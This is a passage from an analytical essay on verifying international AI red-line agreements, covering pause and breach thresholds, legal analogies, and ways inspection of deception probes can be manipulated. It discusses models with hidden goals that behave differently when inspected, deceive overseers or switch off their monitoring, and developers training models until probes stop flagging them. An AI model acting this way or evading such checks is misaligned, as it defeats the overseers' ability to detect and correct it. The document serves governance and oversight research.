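Verma and Tkeshelashvili propose a middle course in which governments depend less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing permission regularly, so that inspectors could respond to a small violation before a large one. They note that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, but that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring that use.

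This is a good answer for models that make small mistakes first, but a weaker one for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something serious, since there may be no minor violation to notice. The fourth premise therefore matters most for the models that are hardest to identify. Nobody knows how common such models are, so the case for acting early has to justify acting under uncertainty.

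### How sure is sure enough?

Decision theory offers a simple way to calculate how much certainty an action needs. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the forbidden disposition. Let *C* be the cost of acting if it does not, and *H* the loss from failing to act if it does. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*C*, because acting is a mistake only if the model is innocent. The expected loss from waiting is *pH*. Acting is better when

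*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose a mistaken pause does 1 unit of harm, through lost revenue and delayed benefits to users, and failing to pause a dangerous model does 50. Pausing is then justified if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent. In the calculation based on bird-labs, one flag raised the probability of a hidden goal from 1 percent to about 32 percent, which is well above that threshold and would justify a pause.

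A breach finding needs a separate calculation because the pause has already removed most of the danger. Suppose a false finding does 20 units of harm by labeling an innocent state a violator and discrediting the agreement. If a true finding adds only 1 unit of benefit beyond the pause, the probability threshold for declaring a breach is 20 ÷ (20 + 1), or about 95 percent. At a probability of 32 percent, the body should pause the model without declaring a breach.

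With the errors weighted this way, a pause requires odds of at least 1 to 50, and a finding requires 20 to 1, which is a thousand times higher. Whatever the inspectors believed before the flag, they need evidence a thousand times stronger to make a finding against the model than to pause it.

The earlier example of 10,000 models, of which 100 had a hidden goal, can show what different policies would cost:

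| Policy | Cost of mistaken pauses | Loss from dangerous models left in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause no models | 0 | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Pause every model | 9,900 × 1 = 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Pause only flagged models | 198 × 1 = 198 | 6 × 50 = 300 | 498 |

Pausing only the flagged models has by far the lowest total cost, even though about two thirds of those pauses would be mistakes. Issuing breach findings against all 292 flagged models would add 3,960 in costs (198 mistaken findings at 20 each) and only 94 in benefits. These totals assume a probe as good as the one for bird-labs. If the probe caught only 5 percent of the dangerous models, pausing the flagged ones would cost 4,948 in total, only slightly less than doing nothing.

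The values 1, 20 and 50 are invented, and changing them changes the thresholds. If the harm from failing to pause a dangerous model were only 5, a pause would require a probability of about 17 percent. If it were 1,000, a probability of about one in 1,000 would be enough, and a body that imagined terrible enough harms could justify pausing almost any model. *H* should therefore include only harm that the pause would prevent, averaged over both petty and dangerous goals.

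The low threshold would also mean pausing every new model if 1 in 10 had a hidden goal, because the probability for each would exceed 2 percent before anyone ran a probe. Some people would accept this result, which resembles the Beijing scientists' proposal that developers should have to show that their models are safe. Someone who finds this result absurd has a reason to think that the 50 in the formula is too high or that the 1 is too low.

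The loss from a pause also grows with its length. If each month causes a loss of 1, two years cause a loss of 24. With *H* still at 50, the threshold rises to 24 ÷ 74, or about 32 percent, which is roughly the probability after a single flag. A long pause would then be hard to defend unless inspectors had found further evidence in the meantime.

The 95 percent threshold for a finding assumes that the body can pause a model. If only a breach finding could remove a model from use, a true finding would prevent the whole loss of 50. The threshold would then fall to 20 ÷ 70, or about 29 percent, and the flagged model would exceed it. A body with no milder power would therefore have a reason to find a breach even when one probably had not occurred.

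### Pacemakers that might fail

Product safety law already allows action over a product even if nobody has found a fault in that particular one. In 2005 a manufacturer that later became part of Boston Scientific warned doctors that a component used to seal some of its pacemakers could gradually degrade, draining the battery early and possibly stopping the device without warning. Doctors replaced the pacemakers of two German patients, and the patients' insurer asked the company to pay.

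According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, the insurer presented expert evidence that premature failure was 17 to 20 times as likely as normal. The company replied that nobody had shown these two pacemakers to be faulty. By then nobody could check, because someone had destroyed them untested, according to Courthouse News.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case on 5 March 2015 that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that a particular one is faulty. The judges stressed the patients' vulnerability and the device's "abnormal potential for damage" (West, *Defective Products*, 2015). The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had argued that the law could not serve its preventive purpose if people had to wait for actual damage (quoted by the law firm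 Michelmores).

Manufacturers' lawyers criticised the ruling. In *European Court Ruling On Product Liability For Defective Medical Devices* (2015), Hunton & Williams objects that each device had a more than 99 percent chance of working properly. The firm fears that the same reasoning could make a whole line of household thermostats count as defective because 1 percent might misread the temperature. West reads the ruling more narrowly and emphasises that it does not cover all products.

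Under the formula, pacemakers and thermostats might deserve different treatment. With a 1 percent chance of failure, replacement makes sense if a failure would be more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary replacement. That is plausible for a pacemaker, whose failure could kill the patient, but much less plausible for a thermostat. Replacing a pacemaker also carries the risks of surgery. The Court did not do this arithmetic, but its emphasis on vulnerable patients and severe damage is consistent with the result.

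A companion case concerned defibrillators, implants that give the heart a shock when its rhythm becomes dangerous. A magnetic switch could stick and prevent the shock. The manufacturer recommended leaving the device in place and turning off the switch's function. The Court left the German court to decide whether this was enough or patients needed a new device. Suspicion of a defect can justify a simple remedy without settling whether a more drastic one is justified.

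Under the EU's product liability law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A high enough risk of failure is itself a defect, so every pacemaker in a series can be called defective without individual proof that each one is faulty. The experts could prove the risk without opening the two pacemakers. The law also does not require fault, so the company had to pay without anyone deciding that it had behaved badly.

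Negotiators could write a red line in the same way, prohibiting any model whose chance of having a hidden goal exceeds a certain limit. Inspectors might then be 95 percent sure that the chance was above 2 percent while remaining quite unsure whether the model had a hidden goal. They would still need to agree on how likely a hidden goal was before the flag, which is what the accused state and its rival disagree about most.

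### Grounded aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying a type of aircraft. The agency must first find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. It does not have to find the fault in each aircraft or wait for a crash. An operator breaks the law by flying without complying with the order, not by owning an aircraft with the fault.

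In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787s operated by Japanese airlines within ten days, one parked in Boston and one in flight over Japan. Nobody died. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded American 787s before anyone knew why the batteries had failed, and let them fly again that April after Boeing had redesigned the battery system. The agency could act first and investigate afterwards because it was not accusing Boeing or the airlines of anything.

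### What pacemakers and batteries have that models lack

In both industries, someone had physically confirmed a fault in at least some units. The pacemaker company had found the failing seal through its own quality checks, and American investigators had a burnt battery to take apart. They did not know how many other units had the same fault. In the running case, nobody has confirmed a hidden goal in any copy of the model. All the copies have the same weights, so inspecting more of them would not help.

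Engineers also knew what a failed seal or battery looked like. The inspectors' probe was developed on other companies' models, and nobody has checked what it responds to in this model. Relying on it is a little like recalling a new pacemaker because an X-ray shows a shadow that once meant trouble in a different brand. The shadow could justify pausing implants for a few weeks, but the manufacturer could reasonably ask someone to open one of the devices and examine it.

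Seth and Sankarapu add that safety rules for aircraft and medical devices work partly because engineers understand relatively well how these products fail, and because physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which they operate. General-purpose models have no such limits. A model may also behave differently when it is being inspected, unlike a seal, which degrades at the same rate either way.

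The closest equivalent to a faulty production series would be a group of similarly trained models from one company. If one of them had demonstrably acted on a hidden goal, inspectors would have a confirmed fault and a reason to suspect the others. A flag on a related model would then deserve much more weight than the flag in the running case, where no related model has been shown to act on a hidden goal.

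## The thought-crime objection

The flagged model has done nothing except answer questions, so the state defending it might protest that a breach finding would punish a thought. That protest could mean at least three things:

- Punishing anyone for a thought is morally wrong, however dangerous the thought.
- Many of those who think about doing wrong never do it, so a thought is a poor basis for predicting harm.
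- The accused is a state or a company, which may not have known about the model's disposition, let alone chosen it.

Whether a reading of the model is accurate and whether its developer is to blame need separate answers, because a developer's fault has no bearing on whether the reading is accurate. Even if the reading were perfect, it would be unfair to blame a developer who could not have known what it had built.

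### Why punishing thought might wrong the thinker

Most lawyers accept that the state must not punish people for beliefs, desires, fantasies or intentions they have not acted on. In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow asks what justifies this rule and rejects the usual answers, which are that mere thoughts are harmless, innocent or impossible to prove.

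Someone who has firmly decided to kill an enemy, and has the means to do it, may be as dangerous as a reckless driver or someone who keeps unstable explosives, both of whom the law punishes. Mendlow thinks that forming the intention is also wrongful, since the intended victim could reasonably resent it and demand an apology.

People constantly learn each other's intentions from what they say. The US federal carjacking law covers a robber who was willing to kill the driver if necessary, even if he took no step towards killing anyone. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the prosecution seems to have proved this willingness entirely from an accomplice's account of the plan.

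If some thoughts are dangerous, wrongful and provable, the ban on punishing them needs another basis. Mendlow derives it from two principles:

1. The state may punish a type of wrong only if it may, in principle, use force to stop that wrong simply because it is wrong. Mendlow calls this the *Enforceability Constraint*. For example, the police may seize stolen goods from a thief, and the state may punish theft.
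2. The state may not forcibly change a person's thoughts simply because they are wrong. This follows from a right of *mental integrity*.

Suppose the police had a device that reliably detected murderous intentions and removed them without doing any other damage. Mendlow thinks using it to enforce the law would still violate the person's rights. By the first principle, the state may not punish the intention either. On this view, punishing thought is wrong because it is an indirect form of mind control.

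The right has limits. US prison authorities may forcibly medicate a dangerous, seriously mentally ill inmate if the treatment is also in the inmate's medical interest. Mendlow would even accept detaining people for a thought alone if nothing else could protect the public, though he doubts that a state could ever show this. US laws that allow preventive detention of "sexually violent predators" require proof of earlier violence. The argument therefore restricts punishment much more tightly than prevention.

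CrimProf Blog's *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019) summarises a reply that reverses the link between punishing and controlling. Brennan-Marquez argues that the state may not forcibly stop what it may not punish. If only this reversed principle holds, a ban on mind control does not establish a ban on punishing thoughts. Brennan-Marquez also objects that Mendlow's principle would let the state directly control anything it may punish.

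*Think Again* (Wallace-Wolf, 2021) defends the ban without relying on that link. It argues that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, and that thinking includes believing and intending whatever seems warranted, even when the result is odious.

A court can still consider the purpose behind an act. Mendlow (2020) argues in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* that punishment should always target the criminal action, never the accompanying mental state as a separate wrong. If a model has rented servers without permission, inspectors can use its internals to find out why without making the case about thought.

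### What an AI would have to be

Mendlow's argument protects a model only if the model has a right of mental integrity. He suspects that this right comes from personhood, because the contents of someone's mind largely make them who they are, and a person has an interest in controlling who they are. On that view, an AI would have to be a person in this sense, or close enough to one to have a stake in what it becomes. Having goals only in the loose sense that a thermostat has one would not be enough. Wallace-Wolf's argument likewise applies only to a being with a moral interest in thinking.

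Anyone who believes that current models qualify for protection of their mental integrity should worry about much more than breach findings. Developers routinely train out dispositions they consider undesirable, without asking for the model's consent. Researchers who steer a model's activations do something quite similar to what Mendlow's imaginary device does. It would be strange to forbid breach findings to protect a model's mental integrity while still allowing its developer to retrain it.

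If models have no such right, Mendlow's argument does not protect them. It also gives no reason to punish them, since the Enforceability Constraint only sets a condition that punishment must meet. In any case, the penalties for a breach fall on a state or a company, and the inspectors in the running case have not read the mind of anyone who works there.

### The step from thought to action

The objection about prediction applies whether or not a model has rights, and it is strongest against punishing desires and fantasies. Mendlow notes that wanting to kill someone does not commit a person to anything, while an intention to kill commits them to watching for an opportunity and taking it. People do abandon intentions, but an intention still makes the act more likely.

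Courts can find it hard to tell an intention from a fantasy. Mendlow mentions the "Cannibal Cop" case, in which a jury convicted a New York police officer of conspiracy to kidnap after he had talked with strangers online about kidnapping and eating women. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and an appeals court agreed in 2015 because the evidence fitted a fantasy just as well as a real plan. It is similarly hard to tell from a deception probe whether a model is deceiving someone or playing a part.

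The law of attempt deals with this by requiring some conduct. The Model Penal Code is a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on. Under the Code, someone can be guilty of attempting a crime they did not finish if they purposely took a "substantial step" towards it. A step counts only if it is "strongly corroborative" of the criminal purpose.

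The Code's examples include lying in wait for the victim, scouting the location, and possessing tools specially designed for the crime. A man who tells a friend that he would like to rob a bank has not attempted a robbery, but he probably has if he is sitting outside the bank with a mask, a gun and a drawing of the vault.

Requiring a step helps separate people who would act from people who only talk. It also gives the court evidence of purpose besides the suspect's own words. Under the Code, a person who voluntarily and completely gives up the plan has a defence, so people can still change their minds after taking the step.

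One older test required the step to be sufficient evidence of the intention by itself. Mendlow explains that lawyers widely rejected this test, partly because almost no act could pass it. In an example he borrows from the legal scholar Glanville Williams, a man walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and lights a match. He may want to smoke or to burn the hay. If he later confesses to planning a fire and the court believes him, it no longer matters that the act was ambiguous. The Code takes a middle position in which the step must strongly support the purpose but need not prove it by itself.

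In the running case, the model's only relevant acts are its denials, and an honest model would give the same ones. The denials are like the match, and the probe, like the confession, would have to supply the evidence of intent. That would not satisfy the Code, because the conduct itself does not indicate a hidden goal. If the model had tried to switch off its own monitoring, the inspectors would have something much closer to a substantial step.

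However, the comparison with people understates the danger from a real disposition. A person who would betray a friend in one very unusual situation may never encounter it. If a model would deceive its overseers in a situation that arises once in a million conversations, and it has 10 million conversations a day, it will encounter that situation about ten times a day.

But an alarming reading may not indicate a disposition to do wrong. The feature for unsafe code, for example, could lead Mythos Preview to refuse a task, just as someone thinking hard about why theft is wrong may be about to resist the temptation to steal. The objection is therefore strongest when an accuser infers a disposition from an active concept, and much weaker once someone has established the disposition.

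### Why possession can be a crime

Possession offences apply even earlier than the law of attempt. Someone who keeps unlicensed explosives in a garage can be guilty of a crime without any plan to use them. The explosives might go off by accident, or a thief might take them, and a law that applied only after an explosion would come too late to prevent the harm. Mendlow argues that acquiring a very deadly weapon can deserve public condemnation even if the owner stores it safely and keeps control of the risk.

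The wrong that a possession offence punishes is not always obvious. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of another of Mendlow's papers raises the question of whether laws against possessing child pornography aim partly at the thoughts that the images produce. Explosives don't raise this doubt because they are dangerous whatever their owner thinks about them.

To its developer, a model with a hidden goal is more like a box of explosives than a thought. The company owns it and stores it on its computers, and someone could steal it. A property line works like a possession offence because it forbids having a dangerous thing. The dangerous part resembles a thought, but it is not a thought of the company that faces the penalty. This answers the moral objection better than claiming that machines cannot think, because it does not depend on settling what machines are.

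The comparison also sets a demanding standard of proof. Chemists can independently test the contents of the box and agree on the result, but nobody has a comparable test for a hidden goal.

Possession also depends legally on what the owner knew. Under the Model Penal Code, possession counts as an act only if someone knowingly obtained the thing, or knew that they controlled it for long enough to get rid of it. The company in the running case knows that it has the model, but it may not know what is inside, just as a traveller can know that she has a suitcase without knowing that someone has hidden drugs in the lining.

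### Who stands accused

The law can attribute intent to a company even though companies have no minds. In *The Phantom Agent* (May 2026), Daniel Gervais and John Nay proposed treating AI similarly. They argue that courts use intent to decide who is responsible and usually infer it from conduct, and that legal intent has never been just a description of what happens in someone's head.

In one of their examples, the 1954 Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Criminal courts infer purpose from the circumstances, and they convict corporations by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or by combining what several employees knew.

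Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes, without making the system a legal person. Courts would then attribute that conduct to the people or companies responsible, much as employers answer for what employees do at work. Gervais and Nay look for signs of intention in the system's behaviour. In one experiment, they asked an AI agent to set up a server and created obstacles such as missing software and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, they recorded whether the agent kept pursuing the goal and how it changed its approach.

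On this account, internal evidence seems less essential than expected. Courts have long established intent without direct access to anyone's thoughts, and they could do the same for an AI system that has acted. When a system has not acted, there is no conduct to interpret or attribute, just as an employer who may have to pay for an employee's fraud does not have to pay because the employee was secretly willing to commit one.

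A treaty could still hold developers responsible for their models' dispositions, and it would then matter whether liability required fault. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952) on why criminal intent matters. Morissette had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap, believing that the military had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for stealing government property because theft requires criminal intent. A developer that trained its model in good faith, ran every available test and found nothing could offer a similar defense.

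The plea has some weight because developers do not select a model's dispositions one by one. Gervais and Nay describe training a model as closer to growing something than to building it. But a company that releases a powerful system knows that it used an unpredictable method to make it. Gervais and Nay suggest that criminal law could make targeted use of recklessness, which the Model Penal Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The fault would then lie in the decision to release the model, and the accuser would need evidence of what the company knew.

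That evidence may change during an investigation. Before the inspectors report the flag, the company in the running case can say that it had no warning. Afterwards, it can dispute how much the warning is worth, but not that it received one. Avoiding bad news does not always protect a company either, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

A state is one step further from the model than the company that developed it. Under general international law, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, but not normally for what private companies do. It can still be responsible for failing to prevent a danger or warn of it.

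In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that Albania's control of the waters did not prove that it knew about the mines. But Albania kept a close watch on the channel and could have seen anyone laying mines there, so the Court inferred that Albania must have known and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

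A government may know that a company within its borders has trained a large model, but it cannot see a hidden goal by watching the company from outside. A probe result would be weak evidence that the government knew of such a goal, unless someone had sent it the result. Negotiators who want states to be responsible for every forbidden model, whatever the government knew, would have to write that into the agreement.

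### Withdrawal and blame

Supporters of early action can reply that restricting a model is more like recalling a faulty pacemaker than punishing a person, because a recall can protect people without blaming anyone. Mendlow's own theory supports this reply. He thinks the police may use a stun grenade to disrupt a terrorist's intention to detonate a bomb, because their aim is to protect the public rather than to censure the intention. A pause in deployment can be justified in the same way, and it need not imply that the developer did anything wrong.

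The reply is that a breach finding still condemns someone, even if the procedure is called "product safety". People who had no part in training the model could lose work because of the penalties.

Negotiators could reduce the problem by having the inspecting body decide separately whether a model has a forbidden property and whether anyone is to blame for it. The first decision could justify withdrawing the model. Only the second could condemn the developer or the state, and it would require evidence about what people knew and did. Rival governments might still treat a finding about the model as an accusation against the country that produced it, but the official record would give them less support.

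### Readings of human minds in court

Courts have already had to decide how to treat brain tests meant to detect lies or hidden knowledge. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), the defendant wanted to use such a test as evidence. Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors said he had billed public health insurance for more expensive services than the doctors had recorded. He said any mistakes were honest, and he offered a brain scan to support his word.

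The scanner used *functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Steven Laken, whose company sold the test, scanned Semrau while he answered questions about the billing. The first scan indicated honesty, but a second, on a related charge, indicated deception. So Laken shortened the questions and repeated the second test when Semrau was less tired, and this time the result was favourable.

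The trial court refused to let the jury hear about the scans, the jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud, and the appeals court upheld both decisions. Laken reported accuracy of 86 to 97 percent in laboratory studies, though accuracy in one later study was only 71 percent. Those studies used staged crimes, such as "stealing" a ring, and volunteers aged 18 to 50, while Semrau was 63 and faced prison. Nobody knew how often the test erred in such circumstances, and it would be hard to find out, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying.

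The judges had other reasons too. The prosecution had not known about the scans and had no chance to suggest questions. Laken could say only that Semrau had been truthful overall, not which answers were true. The scans showed at most what Semrau believed in 2009 and 2010, not what he had been thinking when he sent the bills years earlier. Inspectors have an advantage here because, if they have the same weights and a record of an old conversation, they can run the model on it again and recompute the activations.

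A month earlier, a Maryland judge had refused to admit similar evidence in a murder trial because scientists did not generally accept it, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) approved of the Sixth Circuit's decision given what was known at the time. The Sixth Circuit judges thought a more reliable technology might one day be admissible.

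Better technology alone would not have satisfied the Supreme Court of India in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010). Investigators had wanted to use three techniques on people without their consent: the polygraph, questioning under a drug that lowers inhibitions, and a test of the brain's electrical activity. In the brain test, an examiner attaches electrodes to the person's scalp and presents details of the crime among irrelevant words or pictures. A certain electrical response suggests that the person recognises a detail.

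The Court doubted that the techniques were reliable. Someone who had witnessed a murder or read about it in a newspaper might also recognise its details. But the Court also held that forcing anyone to take the tests violated the right against self-incrimination and intruded on mental privacy. The judges said the law should not encourage coercive questioning even when the resulting statements are true. They refused to make an exception for emergencies such as a terrorist plot.

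Some of the courts' reasons concern whether a reading is accurate or fair, and others concern the freedom of the person tested. They apply to AI models very differently:

| Reason for excluding a reading | Court | Does it apply to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the error rate in real cases. | Sixth Circuit | Yes. Researchers have few confirmed cases of strategic deception to test against. |
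| Recognition does not prove involvement. | Supreme Court of India | Yes. A model may represent deception while avoiding it. |
| The other side had no part in the test. | Sixth Circuit | Yes, but inspectors and developers can agree on a joint procedure. |
| The test takes away the choice to stay silent. | Supreme Court of India | Only if the model has a right to keep its thoughts private. |

A developer could not easily use the last of these reasons to object to an inspection of its model. The Indian court objected to extracting a person's own knowledge, which it distinguished from collecting material evidence. For a company under investigation, a model's weights are material evidence. Inspectors who examine them do not make any employee testify, although the company may have good reasons to keep the weights secret.

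Objections based on reliability could weaken as the science improves. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* reports an experiment that used brain imaging and AI to distinguish people who knew something from people who were reckless about it, a difference that can change the seriousness of a crime. The researchers warn against reading too much into the result. But even a perfected technique would intrude on the mental privacy that the Indian court protected.

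In India, test results are inadmissible even when the person agreed to be tested, because people have no conscious control over their responses. But a court may admit evidence that the police discover with the help of a voluntary test, such as a buried knife. A red-lines agreement could usefully adopt a similar rule for models. It could exclude a probe score from a breach finding but allow the use of a falsified training record that inspectors found by following up the score.

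Such a rule works only if the discovery is convincing without the reading from inside the model. *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (Afroze, 2026) criticises American courts for treating a face-recognition match as a mere lead once a detective has "confirmed" it. The detective already knows whom the software picked, so the confirmation is not independent. An inspector who has seen the probe's score might similarly read guilt into an ambiguous training record, so an inspector who has not seen it could give a more independent opinion.

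## Manipulated findings and the incentives a rule creates

Inspectors may misread evidence by accident, but governments and companies may also distort it on purpose, because a finding that a red line was crossed could ruin one country's leading developer and help its competitors. Error rates from research papers don't account for deliberate distortion, since nobody in those experiments was trying to get a wrong answer.

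People can manipulate readings from inside a model, just as they can manipulate accounts or laboratory samples. The kind of mistake that results depends largely on who gains from it:

| Threat | Who gains | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or its government makes a model's readings look innocent. | The accused | False clearance |
| A rival manufactures an alarming result, or reads too much into an ambiguous one. | The accuser | False accusation |
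| Someone presents a different model from the one in use. | Whoever presents it | False clearance if a harmless model replaces a dangerous one, false accusation if the reverse |

### Who benefits from which mistake

Under a breach rule, an alarming reading is grounds for a finding against someone, so negotiators writing one should worry most about dishonest accusers. They should worry most about dishonest developers when writing a clearance rule, because a reassuring reading is then grounds for letting a developer release its model.

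Manipulation can weaken a clean reading much more than a flag. In bird-labs, the probe caught 94 percent of the lies at a 2 percent false-positive rate, so a clean reading was about 16 times as likely from an innocent model as from a dangerous one (98 ÷ 6). If half the developers with a dangerous model made its readings look clean, the probe would miss 53 percent of dangerous models, and a clean reading would be less than twice as likely from an innocent model (98 ÷ 53). A flag would still be 23.5 times as likely from a dangerous model as from an innocent one, down from 47.

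Dishonest accusers can make a flag weaker evidence of a hidden goal. If they fabricated a flag for 1 in 100 models without a hidden goal, a flag would be at most 100 times as likely for a model with one, even if the probe were perfect. If the initial chance of a hidden goal were 1 percent, a flag would raise it to only about 50 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require a fabrication rate below about 1 in 1,900, and nobody can measure that rate in a laboratory.

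The company in the running case wanted a low score, so manipulation by the company is unlikely to explain the flag. Its government would do better to ask who chose the probe and whether they had a reason to want a high score.

### Is it the same model?

Some customers already receive a different model from the one they expect. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research by Gao and colleagues, who checked services offering Llama, a family of open models from Meta, and found that a third deviated from the reference weights. The reason can be commercial, since a smaller or compressed model is cheaper to run. Developers under inspection would have much stronger reasons to substitute a model.

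One safeguard is a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string calculated from the weights. The string does not reveal the weights, but a different set of weights would not match it. If a developer publishes the string when it releases a model, inspectors can later confirm that they have received the same file. The developer can also use the string to show that a rival's alarming result came from an altered copy.

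A matching string does not prove that the provider uses that file to answer customers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check this. For each request, the provider records activations at several points in the calculation, along with strings that commit it to those activations. The customer then picks a part of the calculation and repeats it in secure hardware. If the provider used another model, the results should not match.

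Many checks need this kind of access or cooperation, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out. Outsiders without it can compare a service's behaviour with the approved model's recorded behaviour. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does this for programming assistants, but presents a match only as evidence of the model's identity, not as proof of which weights the service runs.

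Even if the weights are proven to match, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that the same model can behave differently when a company changes its instructions, filters or tools. A single line of instructions switched bird-labs's secret promotion on or off. A developer may also run other models internally and never show them to an auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Checks that the audited model matches the deployed one begin at the second level. Only the fourth level, which they call "treaty-grade", could withstand a determined and well-funded attempt to cheat. In January 2026 they considered that level infeasible, but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

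### Checking a model without seeing its secrets

A government may refuse to hand over a model's weights because rivals could steal them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a report led from the University of Oxford, examines what states could check without exposing such secrets. Its central proposal depends on a neutral data centre that the states build, inspect and guard together:

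1. The developer's own data centre produces commitments to the data it processes, including code and weights.
2. The developer sends the weights to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the weights match the earlier commitment.
4. The inspecting side supplies its tests, also in secret, and the computers run them on the weights.
5. Both sides receive the results, but neither sees the other's data.

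Some leading AI chips already have security features that could support this, or states could install new monitoring devices in the networks that connect the chips. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious work.

The same arrangement could suit a deception probe, which only adds a calculation on the activations. It would hide the weights from the inspecting body and the probe from the developer. But investigating an unexpected flag requires more than a score. Harack and colleagues leave open whether automatic checks would be enough or whether people would have to step in when the results were ambiguous.

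Secret tests create another problem, because the accused state needs to know that they look for what the inspectors claim and do not collect anything else. Harack and colleagues suggest using openly published tests to check the secret ones, though they list this as a question for research.

The data centre also cannot show that a state has no other, undeclared model. Inspectors can partly check for one by accounting for the state's known chips, since chips busy with declared work cannot also train a secret model. This check would miss any chips that the state makes or buys in secret.

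A state's refusal to take part would be weak evidence of guilt. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked, information his enemies could have used against him.

### Making an ambiguous reading look damning

An accuser can make evidence look much stronger than it is without faking anything, by trying many probes and reporting only the one that flagged the model. If 20 probes each have an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm on an honest model, the chance of at least one flag is about 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰). Probes often make the same mistakes, so the real figure may be lower.

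The inspecting body can prevent this by choosing the probes, the questions and the threshold before anyone sees a score. It would also have to settle the rest of the analysis in advance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that attempts to identify which parts of a model produce a behaviour give different answers depending on choices that experts could reasonably make differently. Standardising any one of those choices did not remove the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that a single unstable estimate can lead to unjustified confidence in an audit.

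A threshold that inspectors set in advance may be wrong for a new model, as it was for some small models in the FIBS study. Changing it afterwards could correct the error, but inspectors could also keep changing it until they got the result they wanted.

**Blind trials** would make bias harder to act on. Organisers could give a team ten models, five with a planted hidden goal and five without, and ask which are which. A team that guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all ten right. The organisers could also add the accused model under a code number, so that a hostile team would not know which score to inflate, but the team might recognise the model from its answers. Success with planted goals also does not guarantee success with a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training.

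**Replication by rival states** would protect against an invented result. A finding is more convincing if a team from an ally of the accused state reproduces it. Brundage and colleagues include several separately chosen teams, with no shared dependencies, in their highest level of assurance. But a partisan team could block any finding by reporting that it couldn't reproduce the result.

Some methods are also hard to reproduce, even for honest researchers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether others can reproduce their results, and whether they predict what a model will do. None clearly passes all three tests. Probes pass on reproducibility, while sparse autoencoders, which researchers commonly use to find learned features, fail. Even a perfectly reproducible score may be misleading, because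 a probe that reacts to the topic of deception, rather than to deception itself, will do so whichever country runs it.

**Disclosing the probe to the accused** could expose that kind of mistake. The company in the running case could test it on an older model that everyone accepts as honest. If the probe also flagged that model's denials, the accusation would look much weaker. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

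A company that knows exactly how inspectors will examine its next model can prepare for the examination. The inspecting body could protect the current case by revealing its method only after the company has committed to a set of weights. For the next case, it might need a new probe, and it would know less about how often that probe errs.

### Reasons not to look

Suppose a company is certain that its model has no hidden goal, and that a breach finding would cost it $100 million. If a flag from a probe is enough on its own for a finding, and the probe has a 2 percent false-positive rate, running the probe would cost the company $2 million on average. The company also expects to learn nothing from the probe, so even an honest company would have a reason not to run it.

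Companies already respond to legal risk in this way. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal guidance that discourages engineers from putting safety concerns in writing. In its example, an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, and the email later helps someone sue the company. The paper argues that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger unless the law requires documentation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that organisations bury investigation findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence.

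Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that US prosecutors can sometimes use deliberate ignorance, or *wilful blindness*, to prove a guilty state of mind. This might work against a company that cancelled a test after an engineer warned of a problem, but it would be harder to use against one that had never built a deception probe and had no particular reason to suspect its model.

### Training until the readings look clean

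A company that expects inspectors to run a probe on its model has an incentive to run the probe first, in private, and keep training the model until the probe no longer flags it. This training might make the model honest, or it might only make its dishonesty harder to detect.

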